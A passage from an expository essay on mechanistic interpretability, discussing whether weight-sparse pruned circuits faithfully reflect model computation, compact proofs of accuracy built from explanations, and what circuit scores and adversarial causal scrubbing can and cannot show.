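This is stronger evidence than the repeated names in IOI. We would expect a model that averages over brackets to have trouble with long lists, but we wouldn't expect this of a model that counts them. But dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. They may also use an average, or long lists may be hard for some other reason, in which case we learn less from the failure about this particular circuit.

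Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits in this detail and chose them because they looked simple. In a few places, they also removed parts of the bracket circuit that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They think this was probably harmless but warn that it can hide a part's other functions.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, written as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not match the model's "true computations".

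There is some reason to take this seriously, because the pruning selects for circuits that do the task with few parts, whether or not they do it the way the intact model does. A small circuit could therefore reach the target loss by a shortcut that only works when the rest of the model is held at its average. An accurate explanation of that circuit could then be wrong about the model. This objection applies less to the failure on long lists, because that failure occurred in the unpruned model. Answering it for the quotation-mark circuit would require a comparable prediction.

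Some later work supports the claim that the parts of these models are easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. It also reports that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Knowing what a weight does in one setting doesn't settle whether the model uses a particular pruned circuit.

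### Proofs built from an explanation

All of this evidence comes from trying examples, which leaves open what happens on the rest. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) instead uses an explanation to prove a minimum level of accuracy. The proof takes the form of a program, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls a verifier and writes as

$$V(\theta, E)$$

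where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $E$ for the explanation. The verifier returns an accuracy that the model is certain to reach or exceed on a given set of inputs.

The test case was a small transformer that reads several numbers and outputs the largest. Suppose it reads four numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A verifier can prove the model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them, without understanding how it works. But as the list gets longer, there are soon too many inputs to check.

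Now suppose the explanation is that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. The verifier can check from the weights that the larger number in every pair gets enough extra attention, and that copying each number makes it the most likely output. This takes thousands of checks instead of millions of runs.

If the explanation is wrong, the checks fail and the verifier can guarantee only a low accuracy. This would happen if someone claimed that the model attends to the smallest number. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the verifier relies only on what it has checked. A short proof with a bound close to the model's real accuracy is therefore good evidence that the explanation describes something real in the weights. The proof also doesn't depend on a choice of replacement activations, which is an advantage over every score based on ablation.

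So far, the method has worked only on very simple models. The paper's model has one layer and no MLPs or layer norms, while GPT-2 small has twelve layers with both. Even for this simple model, the researchers could not much shorten the part of the proof that covers what the attention heads copy. They also acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the model.

The main obstacle is small errors without any pattern. An explanation usually leaves some of these out, and a worst-case proof has to assume that they all hurt performance at once. Suppose 100 such errors each shift a logit up or down by 0.1. In the worst case they add up to 10, enough to erase a large lead for the right answer. If their directions are independent and random, the typical total is only about $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$. These errors can compound over many layers, so even a good explanation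 may give a useless guarantee. The paper suggests estimating the typical case instead, but such estimates would no longer be proofs.

### What a score without an explanation is good for

The fourth premise is unnecessary for some purposes. Someone who wants to edit a behaviour needs to know which parts to change, and can then test the edited model directly. Replacing the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads reversed GPT-2 small's answer, and that effect does not depend on how the heads are labelled. A monitor that warns of a behaviour needs activations that reliably occur with it, even if the account of how they arise is wrong.

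Finding the right parts also makes further study much easier, because researchers can examine 26 heads instead of 144. Wang and colleagues tested for copying and attention after they had found which heads to test. An incomplete circuit with no explanation is still valuable as a first step. But the explained fraction isn't always the best guide even to which parts matter. Someone who wants to edit the model cares about what happens when the parts change in the intact model, and removing all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

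Low scores can be more informative than high ones. If a hypothesis implies that a circuit will score well and it scores badly, something in the hypothesis or the test is wrong. For example, the researchers revised their early account of the induction heads after it recovered only 35% of the loss. A high score is weaker evidence, since false hypotheses can also imply high scores. Even a low score needs careful interpretation, because the test may be at fault. The sports-players circuit's 0% was due in large part to false signals from the replacement prompts.

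One of the researchers behind causal scrubbing came to a similar view. They regretted calling it a test of hypotheses and would have preferred to say that it derives a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can then compare with what the model does. They also suggested a stricter version, in which an opponent chooses the permitted activation swaps that make the hypothesis look worst, instead of the swaps being random.

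This would catch some mistakes that the average score misses. In the earlier example of a program that returns the first of two bits, random swaps didn't expose the false hypothesis that it returns the second. An opponent who could choose the first bit for each input would expose it by making the program wrong every time.
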